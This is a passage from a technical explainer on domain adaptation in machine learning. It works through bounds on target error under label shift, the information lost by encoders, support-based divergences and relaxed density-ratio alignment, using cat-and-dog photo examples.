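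| 60% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the shop sells only dog products, so none of its photos show cats, while 10% of the home photos do. Let the encoder output a bit that is 1 for 55% of the product photos and 45% of the home photos. The total variation distance between the product and home photos is 0.10 for both the labels and the features, so the linear bound is 0. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.228 for the labels and 0.085 for the features, which gives a bound of about 0.010.

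Total variation is the same for a change from 0% to 10% as for a change from 45% to 55%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is larger for the change from 0% to 10%, because a cat photo could then come from only one domain, whereas a bit value that is slightly more common in one domain is only weak evidence of where a photo came from. Both bounds are valid, so the larger one applies in each case. Even the larger bound is weak here, since the best classifier on this bit calls every photo a dog and has a joint error of 0.10.

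### More classes, other discriminators and separate encoders

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the Jensen-Shannon bound to any number of classes. Only the step comparing predicted with true labels needs a new proof. When a classifier mistakes a rabbit for a cat, it predicts one fewer rabbit and one more cat, so the total variation distance between the distributions of predicted and true labels still can't exceed the error rate. The same reasoning extends the linear bound. For example, if cats, dogs and rabbits make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the source but 60%, 20% and 20% of the target, perfect alignment forces a joint error of at least 0.20.

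They also extended the bound to conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN), whose name suggests that the method might avoid the problem. In CDAN, the discriminator receives the features combined with the classifier's prediction. With 10 classes and 256 features, its input is 2,560 numbers, in one block of 256 per class. If the classifier puts all its probability on one class, that class's block contains the features and the others contain zeros.

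The discriminator can therefore compare home photos classified as cats with product photos classified as cats. But the position of the nonzero block determines the predicted class. If the discriminator's inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the predicted classes must also have the same proportions, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. CDAN conditions on predicted classes, but avoiding the bound would require conditioning on the true ones. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the result covers any input that determines the prediction, including any combination of network layers that contains the final one.

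Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that the bound stays the same when the source and target have separate encoders, which some methods use to gain more freedom in matching the features. The proof relies only on the feature distributions and the fact that both domains share one classifier. The bound would not apply if each domain had its own classifier, since the two classifiers could label the same features "cat" at home and "dog" in the shop. Without target labels, though, developers would have no direct way to train the target classifier.

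More unlabelled data does not help, because the bounds apply to the true distributions. They would hold even if developers had infinitely many photos.

### Does a weak discriminator escape the bound?

A real discriminator may fail to tell the domains apart even when their features still differ. That difference might be large enough to allow an accurate classifier.

Alignment forces some error when class proportions differ, provided the allowed discriminators include one built from the classifier's predictions. Suppose cats appear in 75% of home photos and 50% of product photos, the rest show dogs, and a classifier labels every photo correctly. A discriminator that guesses "home" when the classifier predicts "cat" and "product" when it predicts "dog" is right for 75% of the home photos and 50% of the product photos, an average of 62.5%. If alignment means that no allowed discriminator does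 better than chance, the classifier can't be right about every photo.

The general version uses a weaker measure of difference, which Zhao and colleagues define for a class $H$ of binary rules on the features. Each rule outputs 1 for some fraction of source features and some fraction of target features, and $d_H$ is the largest gap between the two fractions over all rules in $H$. If $H$ contains the classifier $h$, then $|q_S-q_T|\le d_H(Z_S,Z_T)$, because $h$ is one of the rules in the maximum. Step 2 of the linear proof works with this measure too, and the result is

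$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|p_S-p_T|-d_H(Z_S,Z_T).$$

This inequality is at least as strong as the original because $d_H$ is never larger than the total variation distance. Alignment can be far from perfect and still force the full 0.25 error, as long as the classifier is among the rules that fail to separate the domains.

A discriminator that is simpler than the classifier can miss differences between source and target features that the classifier can use. Zhao and colleagues point out that if $H$ contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", then $d_H$ is zero for every pair of distributions, so fooling such a discriminator places no limit on the classifier. For the same reason, a linear discriminator may not fully constrain a deeper classifier. Poor training can have a similar effect, because a discriminator that has not found the best rule in its class makes the features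 look more closely aligned than they are. In both cases, the classifier can avoid the bound only to the extent that the features remain unaligned.

A small value of some other distance may not mean much either. Suppose the only feature is a number that is 0 for every product photo and 0.01 for every home photo. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1, and a classifier with a threshold at 0.005 could treat the domains completely differently. The bound doesn't force any error here unless the classifier is too smooth to react to such a small change. This problem disappears when the Wasserstein distance is exactly zero, because the distributions are then equal.

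### A ceiling, not a loss

With a source error of zero and perfect alignment, accuracy on the target in the pet example is at most 75%. Whether alignment can improve on source-only training depends on how accurate source-only training already is. If it reaches 60% on home photos, alignment can add up to 15 points, but if it reaches 90%, alignment must lower accuracy by at least 15. When cats look the same in both domains, dogs do too, and the two are easy to tell apart, source-only training may classify every home photo correctly, in which case alignment lowers accuracy by at least 25 points.

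The accuracy ceiling also rises with the source error. If the classifier gets 5% of product photos wrong, the linear lower bound on target error falls to 0.20, so the ceiling rises to 80%.

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues shows that the smallest possible joint error rises as the features become more alike. It does not imply their stronger remark that, if the label proportions differ significantly, minimizing the source error and the feature distance will only increase the target error, because the actual error may start well above the minimum. Suppose that before alignment the source error is zero, the features are a total variation distance of 0.60 apart and the target error is 0.40. The linear bound is then zero. Perfect alignment raises the bound to 0.25, but the target error could still fall to 0.30. Experiments are needed to determine whether accuracy falls in trained networks.

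The bounds can also be much too optimistic. They are zero when the class proportions agree, even in the interval example, where every classifier had a joint error of 1. When the proportions differ, the bounds include only the mistakes that no aligned encoder can avoid. In the worst case of the opening example, the target error was 0.75, three times the minimum.

Developers may not know the ceiling, because it depends on the proportion of cats in the home photos, which they would have to estimate without labels.

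So a small lower bound does not guarantee low target error. For a guarantee, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error with three terms: the source error, a divergence between the domains, and the average gap between the source and target label probabilities for the same input. The last term disappears under covariate shift.

For a classifier on features, covariate shift must hold for the features, which is impossible when alignment is perfect but the class proportions differ. Let $f_S(z)$ and $f_T(z)$ be the probabilities that a product photo and a home photo with features $z$ show a cat. The average of $f_S$ over the features is 0.50, and the average of $f_T$ is 0.75. Since the features have the same distribution in both domains, the average gap between $f_S$ and $f_T$ must be at least 0.25.

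### How much accuracy does each bit of invariance cost?

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study the whole range from no alignment to perfect alignment. They measure how many bits an encoder's features carry about the label $Y$ and how many they carry about the domain $A$, and ask which pairs of values any encoder can reach. Developers want the first value to be high and the second to be low.

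Zhao and colleagues consider two classes and two domains. They assume that the input determines both the label and the domain, so any loss comes from the encoder. They then find two points on the edge of the possible region.

At one of these points the features carry no information about the domain. The most information they can then carry about the label is

$$H(Y)-|p_S-p_T|\,H(A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. In the pet example with equally many photos from each domain, $H(Y)$ is 0.954 bits and $H(A)$ is 1 bit. The features can carry at most 0.704 bits about the label, so 0.25 bits are missing. This is also the lowest possible log loss for any classifier on aligned features, averaged over the two domains.

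We can build an encoder that reaches this limit by sorting the photos into three groups:

| Feature value | Share of each domain | Product photos | Home photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Cats | Cats |
| B | 25% | Dogs | Cats |
| C | 25% | Dogs | Dogs |

The features have the same distribution in both domains. The label is certain for A and C, but a photo mapped to B is equally likely to be a product photo of a dog or a home photo of a cat. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label for 25% of the photos. Whichever label the classifier assigns to B, the joint error is 0.25, so this encoder also reaches the linear bound.

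At the other point, the features carry all the information about the label, which allows a perfect classifier. They must then carry at least as much information about the domain as the label itself does. An encoder that outputs just the correct label reaches this minimum, which in the example is only 0.049 bits, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label distributions.

Developers can also reach every point on the straight line between these two. For example, they can use one encoder for a random half of the photos and the other for the rest, adding a bit to the features to show which encoder was used. In the example, this gives a log loss of 0.125 bits and 0.024 bits of domain information. For classification, Zhao and colleagues prove only that the points on the line are achievable, so an encoder with a better trade-off may exist.

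The line still gives developers a test for a bad encoder. An encoder is certainly suboptimal if

$$\frac{I(A;Z)}{I(A;Y)}+\frac{H(Y\mid Z)}{|p_S-p_T|\,H(A)}>1 ,$$

where $I(A;Z)$ is the information that features carry about the domain, $I(A;Y)$ is the information that labels carry about it, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the features. Suppose an encoder reveals 0.04 bits about the domain and leaves 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the label. The two fractions are 0.82 and 0.40, which add up to 1.22. Some other encoder must therefore keep more label information without revealing more about the domain. But the test requires labels from both domains, which makes it more useful for fairness research than for unsupervised domain adaptation.

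The same labels are available in domain generalization, where developers train on several labelled domains and want a model that works in new ones. If they make the features independent of the training domain, the bound limits accuracy on the training domains, so developers can see the added error in the training loss. This loss weights each domain's errors by the domain's size. If 90% of the pet photos came from the shop, the minimum log loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.117 bits, because a classifier could label everything in group B "dog" and be wrong only about the few home photos there.

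For regression, where the goal is to predict a number, Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the whole frontier. Suppose we want to predict an animal's weight $Y$ from features that reveal little about the camera's resolution $A$, and that the two have a correlation of $\rho>0$. If the features explain a share $\alpha$ of the variance in $A$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and $\rho^2$, then the share of the variance in $Y$ that they explain is at most

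$$\Big(\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}+\rho\sqrt{\alpha}\Big)^2 .$$

This rearranges the published formula. Under a regularity condition on the data, some encoder reaches the limit. With a correlation of 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Variance in resolution explained | Maximum variance in weight explained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% |

Achieving the last bit of invariance reduces explained variance by far the most. Going from 25% to 5% lowers it by 9 points, and going from 5% to 0% lowers it by another 16.

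## What goes wrong when the encoder discards information?

An encoder discards information when it gives different photos the same features. This is harmless if those photos have the same label. If their labels differ, the best prediction for the shared features depends on how common each photo is, which can change between domains.

Suppose again that the encoder keeps only the background. In the shop's photos (the source), 90% of the animals on cushions are cats and 10% are dogs. In the home photos (the target), these percentages are reversed. Covariate shift holds for the photos but not for the features, because the probability that an animal with the cushion features is a cat differs between source and target. A classifier trained on the shop's photos predicts "cat" for these features and is wrong about 90% of the home photos that have them.

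In general, the probability of "cat" given features $z$ in a domain $D$ is

$$p_D(\text{cat}\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z}\,p(\text{cat}\mid x)\,p_D(x)}{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z}\,p_D(x)},$$

with integrals in place of sums for continuous inputs. This is an average over all the photos that the encoder maps to $z$, weighted by how common each is in the domain. Covariate shift keeps $p(\text{cat}\mid x)$ the same but lets the weights change.

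An invertible encoder maps only one photo to each $z$, so the weights have no effect. But the encoder doesn't have to be invertible. If all the photos that share a feature value have the same label probability, the average is the same whatever the weights. For example, an encoder that outputs only the correct label discards almost everything about a photo, but covariate shift still holds for its features. Johansson and colleagues therefore state too strong a condition when they write that the two label probabilities agree for general source and target distributions only if the encoder is invertible.

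The reversal can happen even when the class proportions agree. Suppose half the photos in each domain show animals on cushions and half show animals on grass. On grass, 10% of the animals in the shop's photos are cats, compared with 90% in the home photos. On cushions, these percentages are swapped. Cats then make up half of each domain, and the background features are perfectly aligned. The lower bounds based on class proportions are zero, but the best source classifier using these features has a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0.9.

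### Why encoding lowers one term and raises another

Johansson and colleagues give a short proof (Proposition 1) that encoding can't raise the divergence or lower the best joint error. Let $H$ be the class of all classifiers on photos that combine an allowed encoder with an allowed feature classifier. Fixing the encoder $g$ restricts us to the smaller class $H_g=\{h\circ g\}$.

Two feature classifiers disagree about a photo's features exactly when the corresponding members of $H_g$ disagree about the photo. So the divergence between the features equals the divergence between the photos computed with $H_g$. Using fewer classifiers can't increase the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, or decrease the best joint error, which is a minimum over classifiers.

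In the example with cushions and grass, if every rule on photos or features is allowed, the terms are:

| | On the photos | On the background features |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the best source classifier | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half the divergence | 0.8 | 0 |
| Best joint error | 0 | 1 |
| Upper bound on target error | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Adversarial training would favour the second column if it gave alignment enough weight, because the divergence falls by 0.8 while source error rises by only 0.1.

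### A bound with the disagreement written out

The upper bound that Zhao and colleagues proved replaces the best joint error with a term that is easier to interpret. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the probability of "cat" in the source and target. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_{\tilde H}(S,T)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

Here $d_{\tilde H}$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often two rules in the class disagree by more than some threshold. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling functions, over source or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller average.

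The proof compares $h$ with $f_S$ on the target. By the triangle inequality, the target error is at most the average gap between $h$ and $f_S$ on the target plus the average gap between $f_S$ and $f_T$ there. The average gap between $h$ and $f_S$ over the source is the source error, and averaging over the target instead increases it by at most the divergence. Comparing $h$ with $f_T$ on the source gives the other version.

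This argument requires a class $H$ that contains the labelling functions. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class, but it fails for very small ones. Suppose the only allowed classifier is "always dog", the shop's photos show only dogs, and the home photos show only cats. If $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the same rule, the source error, the divergence and the last term are all zero, but the target error is 1.

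For the background features, $f_S$ and $f_T$ differ by 0.8 at both feature values. The bound is $0.1+0+0.8=0.9$, which is exactly the target error.

Developers can't calculate the last term without target labels, because it depends on $f_T(z)$, the fraction of home photos with features $z$ that show cats. They can use unlabelled home photos to estimate how often each feature value occurs, but not $f_T(z)$. Averaging over source photos doesn't help, because the formula still contains $f_T$.

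Zhao and colleagues say their bound is tighter than the older one on the raw inputs of the interval example, for classifiers that predict 0 inside an interval and 1 outside it. They give 1/2 for the last term of their bound and 1 for the best joint error. But a classifier that predicts 0 only between $-1$ and $-1/2$ is right on the whole source and half the target, so the best joint error is also 1/2.

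### Measuring missing support

Johansson and colleagues take a different approach, because a source and target can have very different distributions without making adaptation hard. If the source includes enough labelled examples of everything in the target, developers can give more weight to the examples that are more common in the target. Their Theorem 2 applies this to features, assuming covariate shift for the inputs. For an error rate, it says

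$$\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)\;\le\;\mathbb E_S\big[w(Z)\,\ell(h(Z),Y)\big]+d_{\text{supp}}(Z_S,Z_T)+\eta ,$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The first term is a reweighted source error. The weight is $w(z)=p_T(z)/p_S(z)$ where the source density $p_S(z)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Elsewhere the weight is 1, to avoid very large weights on a few examples.

The second term, the support divergence, measures how much of the target lies where the source has too few examples. It is

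$$d_{\text{supp}}=\int_{\{z:\;p_S(z)<\tau,\;p_T(z)\ge p_S(z)\}}\big(p_T(z)-p_S(z)\big)\,dz .$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and unlike a density distance it can be zero for two different distributions.

For example, take an encoder with three possible feature values and a threshold of 5%, using shares instead of densities.

| Feature | Source share | Target share | Weight | Error rate on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
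| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 2% |
| B | 38% | 50% | 1.32 | 4% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 1 | 50% |

The reweighted source error is 0.034. Only C has too little support, so the support divergence is $0.30-0.02=0.28$, and the first two terms add up to 0.314. If the label probabilities given the features are the same in both domains, the actual target error is 0.174.

Lowering the threshold to 1% gives C a weight of 15. The support divergence is then zero, and the reweighted error equals the target error. But among 1,000 labelled product photos, only about 20 would have feature C, and errors on those photos would contribute 0.15 of the 0.174 error. A low threshold therefore makes the estimate noisier.

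The third term, $\eta$, is the information loss. It is the classifier's error under the target label probabilities minus its error under the source label probabilities, computed at each feature value and averaged over the target. For the background features this is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The reweighted source error is 0.1 and the support divergence is 0, so the bound is again 0.9. Developers can estimate the first two terms from their data, but they need target labels to estimate $\eta$.

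Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) derive an equality rather than an upper bound in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, for log loss and the best source classifier on the features. The target loss equals the source loss plus a term for changed label probabilities and a term for changed feature frequencies. For the background features, this is $0.469+2.536+0=3.005$ bits. The middle term is $\eta$ computed with log loss. Domain-adversarial training can make the last term zero by aligning the features, but it does not directly reduce the middle one.

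### When a density distance ranks problems wrongly

Johansson and colleagues compare two problems to show that a density distance may not reflect whether the source covers the target. In Problem A, the source covers the whole target, so labelled source data are enough to learn the target labels. In Problem B, part of the target lies outside the source, and the data contain no labels for that part. But the maximum mean discrepancy is larger in Problem A, so a method that penalizes this discrepancy gives the solvable problem the larger penalty. With a threshold of 0.2, the support divergence is 0 for Problem A and 0.33 for Problem B.

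The same thing can happen with total variation. Suppose the shop photographs ten breeds equally often, and all the home photos show one of them. The total variation distance is 0.9, but we can learn from the shop's labelled photos of that breed. Now suppose the home photos show the same mix as the shop's, except that 10% of them are of a breed the shop has never photographed. The distance is only 0.1, but we have no labelled photos of the new breed. With a threshold of 5%, the support divergence is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

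This is a reason to ask for overlap instead of equal distributions, as relaxed forms of alignment do. But the support bound is useless when the domains don't overlap at all, because the support divergence is then 1. Johansson and colleagues prove another version that assumes the loss varies with the features in a known way, such as smoothly. Where the source has few examples, this bound depends only on how much the average of such a function can differ between the domains. It can give a useful guarantee, but developers have to justify the assumption without target labels.

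### An invertible encoder can't create overlap

Requiring the encoder to be invertible would prevent information loss, but an invertible encoder can't bring separate domains together. In each domain, every set of photos has the same probability as the corresponding set of feature values, so encoding doesn't change the total variation distance between the domains. If no photo can occur in both domains, the distance is 1 before and after encoding, and an ideal discriminator always identifies the domain correctly.

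To align two separate domains, an encoder therefore has to give some product photos and home photos the same features. The shift in the interval example is invertible on each domain, but not on the two together. Unlabelled data can't guarantee that the matched photos show the same kind of animal.

Overlapping domains have a similar problem. *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning* (Stojanov, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a set of inputs is more common in one domain than in the other, an encoder that keeps this set separate from all other inputs can't produce aligned features. Suppose kitchen photos make up 30% of the source and 50% of the target. If the encoder maps kitchen photos to values that no other photos share, those values also have probabilities of 30% and 50%.

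Stojanov and colleagues conclude that a single encoder can't align such data, but it can if it gives different groups of inputs the same features. For example, if kitchen photos make up 30% of the source and 50% of the target, and sofa photos make up 50% of the source and 30% of the target, their combined share is 80% in both. An encoder that gives kitchen and sofa photos the same features can therefore align the two domains, but only by discarding the difference between kitchens and sofas.

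Sometimes alignment discards the right information. Wu, Guo and colleagues change the four-quadrant example so that every target input has a first coordinate of 0. In the pet-photo example, this means every home photo has the same neutral background. An encoder that keeps the background maps all home photos to one value and product photos to many, so the two sets of features aren't aligned. Only the encoder that keeps the animal aligns them, and it classifies every home photo correctly.

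They use this to explain why domain-adversarial training works on MNIST digits pasted over colour photographs, even though no image appears in both the source and target domains. In their account, the digit is the only useful signal that the domains share. This explanation is plausible, but their example allows only two encoders, and a more flexible encoder could still match target 3s with source 8s.

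### Reconstruction losses

A reconstruction loss penalizes an encoder when a second network, the decoder, can't recover the input from the features. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, information loss is larger for encoders that are further from invertible, but they don't prove this. If it holds, a reconstruction loss would help, though there are reasons to expect only partial protection.

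If the decoder receives only the features, accurate reconstruction conflicts with alignment. When the two domains are separate, features with enough information to reconstruct a photo also reveal which domain it came from, so they can't be aligned.

If the decoder also receives the domain, it can reconstruct inputs perfectly from aligned features, but this doesn't prevent cross-label matching. In the interval example, the decoder can recover every input exactly by subtracting 1 from each source feature and adding 1 to each target feature, yet the best joint error on the features is still 1.

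Reconstruction losses usually penalize pixel differences whether or not they matter for the label. If an encoder can keep only part of the information in a photo, it may achieve a lower loss by keeping a large background than by keeping the small details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Smaller encoders

Another option is to limit what the encoder can compute. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives an example in which a flexible encoder has a lower training loss than a linear one but a higher target error. The class proportions differ slightly, say 51% cats in the source and 49% in the target. A nonlinear encoder can align the features perfectly and allow zero source error while getting every target input wrong. The best linear encoder has the lowest possible target error but a training loss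 of 0.02, so training would select the nonlinear one.

Their upper bound on target error includes a term for this danger. Take two allowed encoders, put the same classifier on top of each, and calculate how often the two resulting networks disagree in each domain. The term is the largest possible difference between the source and target disagreement rates. Adding more encoders to the class can only increase it. The bound also includes the source error, the divergence between features and a version of the best joint error:

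$$\min_{h',g'}\big[\,2\varepsilon_S(h'\circ g)+\varepsilon_S(h'\circ g')+\varepsilon_T(h'\circ g')\,\big].$$

The target error here uses the best encoder $g'$ in the class, not the trained encoder $g$. If $g$ matches source and target examples that have different labels, $\lambda_g$ rises, but this term doesn't rise in the same way. The term for the range of encoders therefore has to account for that risk.

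Even a small class of encoders can be unsafe. The four-quadrant example has only two encoders, one for each coordinate. With the rule "predict 1 if the feature is positive", they disagree on every source input and agree on every target input, so the new term reaches its maximum of 1. Limiting capacity helps only if it excludes the bad encoders and keeps a good one.

In experiments with domain-adversarial training, Chuang and colleagues varied the depth of the encoder on product reviews, digits and office objects. Target error first fell and then rose as they added layers. When they added up to six layers to the encoder for MNIST digits on colour photographs, target error rose by 19.8% compared with the best depth. The rise was 8.8% when they adapted from photographed house numbers to MNIST with up to 24 added layers. The number of layers mattered more than their width. Source error changed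 much less with depth than target error did, so developers can't use it to choose the depth.

This pattern is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't prove that deeper encoders matched the wrong classes, since deeper networks can also be harder to train. Chuang and colleagues ran a second test that kept the total number of layers fixed and changed which layer they aligned. Moving this layer changed performance by up to 19.5% on the first digit task and 10.4% on the second, and overall network size can't explain those differences.

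One way to choose the encoder's depth without target labels is to train a second aligned network to disagree with the first as often as possible on target inputs, while keeping its source error and the distance between its source and target features low. The rate of disagreement is an estimate of the first network's target error. For domain-adversarial networks, these estimates were off by an average of 0.043 on digits and 0.021 on office objects.

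This requires at least one comparison network to be accurate on the target. If they all make the same mistake, they agree and the estimate is too low. In the four-quadrant example, the animal and background networks disagree about every home photo, so the estimate is 1 for both. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show developers which network is right.

### Telling the encoder which domain it is in

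Sometimes the same input needs a different label in each domain. A reading of 45 degrees is hot in a source domain that uses Celsius and cold in a target domain that uses Fahrenheit. Stojanov and colleagues point out that a shared encoder and classifier must be wrong in at least one domain for every such reading. The reading never contained the unit, so this error isn't caused by the encoder discarding information.

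They therefore give the encoder a second input $\theta$, with one learned value for each domain. A decoder reconstructs the original input from the features and $\theta$. To discourage the encoder from discarding information about the label, they assume that the domains differ as little as possible. During training, the decoder also converts labelled source examples to the target style, using their features with the target's $\theta$. A penalty keeps the converted examples, together with their labels, close to the originals.

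In an ablation study in their supplementary materials, Stojanov and colleagues (2021) report that their full method averaged 90.7% accuracy on six transfers between ImageCLEF image collections, while versions without some of its parts averaged between 87.8% and 89.6%. Combining the parts seems to help there, though the full method beats the best reduced version by only about one point. For product reviews, they report the best accuracy from any training epoch. Developers couldn't pick that epoch without target labels, so those results may overstate accuracy in practice.

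Stojanov and colleagues acknowledge that images often reveal their domain, for instance through brightness, so a single encoder can treat the domains differently without $\theta$ as an input. They expect $\theta$ to matter mainly for low-dimensional data, such as scientific and healthcare measurements. Domain differences also arise when researchers fit scientific models using simulations that don't quite match reality. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) addresses this setting and cites both Stojanov's and Zhao's papers.

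The assumption of minimal change doesn't always identify the right encoder. In the interval example, the correct encoder flips the target and the wrong one only shifts it. With either encoder, the original source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and the converted ones lie between 1 and 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between original and converted examples is therefore 1 bit in both cases, so it can't be used to choose the correct encoder.

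Stojanov and colleagues also assume that the class proportions are the same in both domains. If the proportions differ, the lower bounds still apply, as they do for separate encoders.

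## Does it help to require overlap instead of equal distributions?

Requiring only overlap removes the error that unequal class proportions make unavoidable, but it doesn't prevent target features from matching source features with a different label. A shared classifier can recognize any number of cats at home, as long as their features also occur among the shop's cats. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement of equal distributions with a limit on how much more common a feature may be in the target than in the source.

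### Three parts of the target error

Their argument starts by splitting up the target error. For each feature value $z$, let $r_S(z)$ be the classifier's error rate on source examples with those features, and $r_T(z)$ its error rate on target examples with the same features. Then

$$\varepsilon_T=\varepsilon_S+\int p_T(z)\,\big(r_T(z)-r_S(z)\big)\,dz+\int \big(p_T(z)-p_S(z)\big)\,r_S(z)\,dz .$$

The first integral measures label disagreement and is the same quantity as the information loss $\eta$ in the bound of Johansson and colleagues. Developers can't estimate it without target labels. The second integral measures density mismatch, the extra error that arises when features on which the classifier already fails in the source are more common in home photos.

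Exact alignment removes the density mismatch by making $p_T$ equal to $p_S$. But a difference in density matters only where $r_S$ is above zero, as the following bound makes clear:

$$\int (p_T-p_S)\,r_S\,dz\;\le\;\Big(\sup_z \frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}-1\Big)\,\varepsilon_S .$$

If the source error is zero, the density mismatch adds no target error as long as the ratio of target to source density is bounded. Wu and colleagues write this condition as $p_T(z)/p_S(z)\le 1+\beta$ for every $z$. Setting $\beta=0$ requires exact alignment, because two densities that both integrate to 1 must be equal if one never exceeds the other. With a positive $\beta$, every target feature must still occur in the source, but the source may have features that the target lacks.

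### How large does β have to be?

In the pet example, cats make up 50% of the product photos and 75% of the home photos. An encoder that gives all cats one set of features and all dogs another has a density ratio of $0.75/0.50=1.5$ for cats and $0.25/0.50=0.5$ for dogs. The larger ratio sets the requirement, so $\beta=0.5$ is enough. Proposition 3.2 in the same paper states the general rule. For any class proportions $p_S$ and $p_T$, there are domains and an encoder that allow zero error in both while keeping the ratio at or below

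$$\max\Big\{\frac{p_T}{p_S},\;\frac{1-p_T}{1-p_S}\Big\}.$$

In the proof, the source is spread evenly over one interval and the target evenly over another. The encoder compresses the home cats' interval from a length of 0.75 into the 0.50 that the shop's cats occupy, and stretches the home dogs' interval from 0.25 to 0.50.

If $\beta$ is too small, some target error is unavoidable. A classifier with no source errors predicts "cat" for half the product photos, so it can predict "cat" for at most $(1+\beta)\times 50\%$ of the home photos. With $\beta=0.2$ that limit is 60%, so the classifier misses at least 15 of the 75 cats in every 100 home photos. With $\beta=0$ it misses at least 25, as under exact alignment.

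If $\beta$ is too large, a small source error can become a much larger target error. Suppose the classifier fails on a feature that 2% of product photos have. With $\beta=0.5$, up to 3% of home photos can have this feature, but with $\beta=4$, up to 10% can.

The right value of $\beta$ depends on the target's class proportions, which developers usually don't know. Wu and colleagues suggest a moderate value such as 2 or 4, or an estimate from prior knowledge. They found no clear relation between $\beta$ and accuracy once $\beta$ was large enough for the change in proportions. With two balanced source classes, $\beta=1$ covers every target, since no class can more than double its share. With ten balanced classes, even 4 may be too small. If one class grows from 10% of the source to 60% of the target, the ratio is 6 and $\beta$ must be at least 5.

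Classes that are much rarer in the source than in the target require the largest $\beta$. Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation*, study label shift with any number of classes. If each class has some region of its own, the condition can hold only if $\beta$ is at least the largest value of $q_k/p_k-1$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the source and target shares of class $k$. If rabbits make up 1% of the product photos and 20% of the home photos, $\beta$ has to be at least 19. A $\beta$ of 19 would also let any other feature be up to 20 times as common in the target as in the source.

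They propose giving each class its own allowance $\beta_k$, so that the condition becomes

$$p_T(z)\le p_S(z)+\sum_k \beta_k\,p_S(z\mid k).$$

Under label shift, a class needs an allowance only if its share grows, and the allowance it needs equals that growth. The rabbits need 0.19, and the allowances for all classes never need to add up to more than 1. In the resulting bound on target error, each class's allowance multiplies the source errors permitted within that class. A classifier that is accurate overall but misses most rabbits would therefore have a weak guarantee.

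### Training with a limited density ratio

Wu and colleagues give three ways to build the condition into adversarial training. Each replaces the usual distance between feature distributions with one that is zero whenever the ratio stays within the limit.

One method, from Wu and colleagues, changes the divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and its relatives average a convex function of the density ratio. The method replaces the curve with a straight line over the range of allowed ratios, which makes the divergence zero if every ratio is in that range. In practice, this amounts to capping the discriminator's output. An ideal discriminator outputs $p_S/(p_S+p_T)$, the probability that a feature came from the source, which is at least $1/(2+\beta)$ wherever the ratio is allowed. With a cap of $1/(2+\beta)$, or 0.4 for $\beta=0.5$, the discriminator's best output is the same for all such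 features, so the encoder gets no training signal from them. Where target features are too dense, the best output falls below the cap and the encoder still receives a penalty.

Another method relaxes the Wasserstein distance. It measures the average distance the target features must move until their density is nowhere more than $1+\beta$ times the source density. To estimate this, developers train a network $c$ to maximize $\mathbb E_T[c(Z)]-(1+\beta)\,\mathbb E_S[c(Z)]$. The network's output can't be negative, and its outputs for any two feature values can't differ by more than the distance between those values.

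The remaining method leaves out part of the source and requires only a small change to ordinary domain-adversarial training. With $\beta=0.5$ and a batch of 60 product photos and 60 home photos, a training step goes as follows.

1. Pass all the photos through the encoder, and let the discriminator score each product photo for how much its features resemble those of home photos.
2. Sort the product photos by this score. Keep the top fraction $1/(1+\beta)$, which is 40 photos, and leave the other 20 out of the domain loss.
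3. Compute the domain loss from the 40 kept photos and all 60 home photos, averaging within each group so that both domains count equally. Update the discriminator to lower this loss.
4. Update the classifier and the encoder as usual, with the label loss computed on all 60 product photos.

Suppose the batch contains 30 of the shop's cats and 30 of its dogs. Cat features are more common at home, so a good discriminator gives them higher scores. The top 40 are then 30 cats and 10 dogs. That is 75% cats, the same as at home, so an accurate encoder now incurs no penalty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting within small batches has no theoretical justification, but they found it worked well.

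### Overlap still allows the wrong match

An encoder can meet the density condition and still swap the classes. For example, it can give home cats the features of the shop's dogs, and home dogs the features of the shop's cats. The ratios are again 1.5 and 0.5, so this encoder also meets the condition with $\beta=0.5$. The table compares it with an encoder that outputs the correct label and with the best exactly aligned encoder, assuming zero source error.

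| Encoder | Largest density ratio | Label disagreement | Density mismatch | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly aligned, best case | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outputs the correct label | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps home cats and dogs | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

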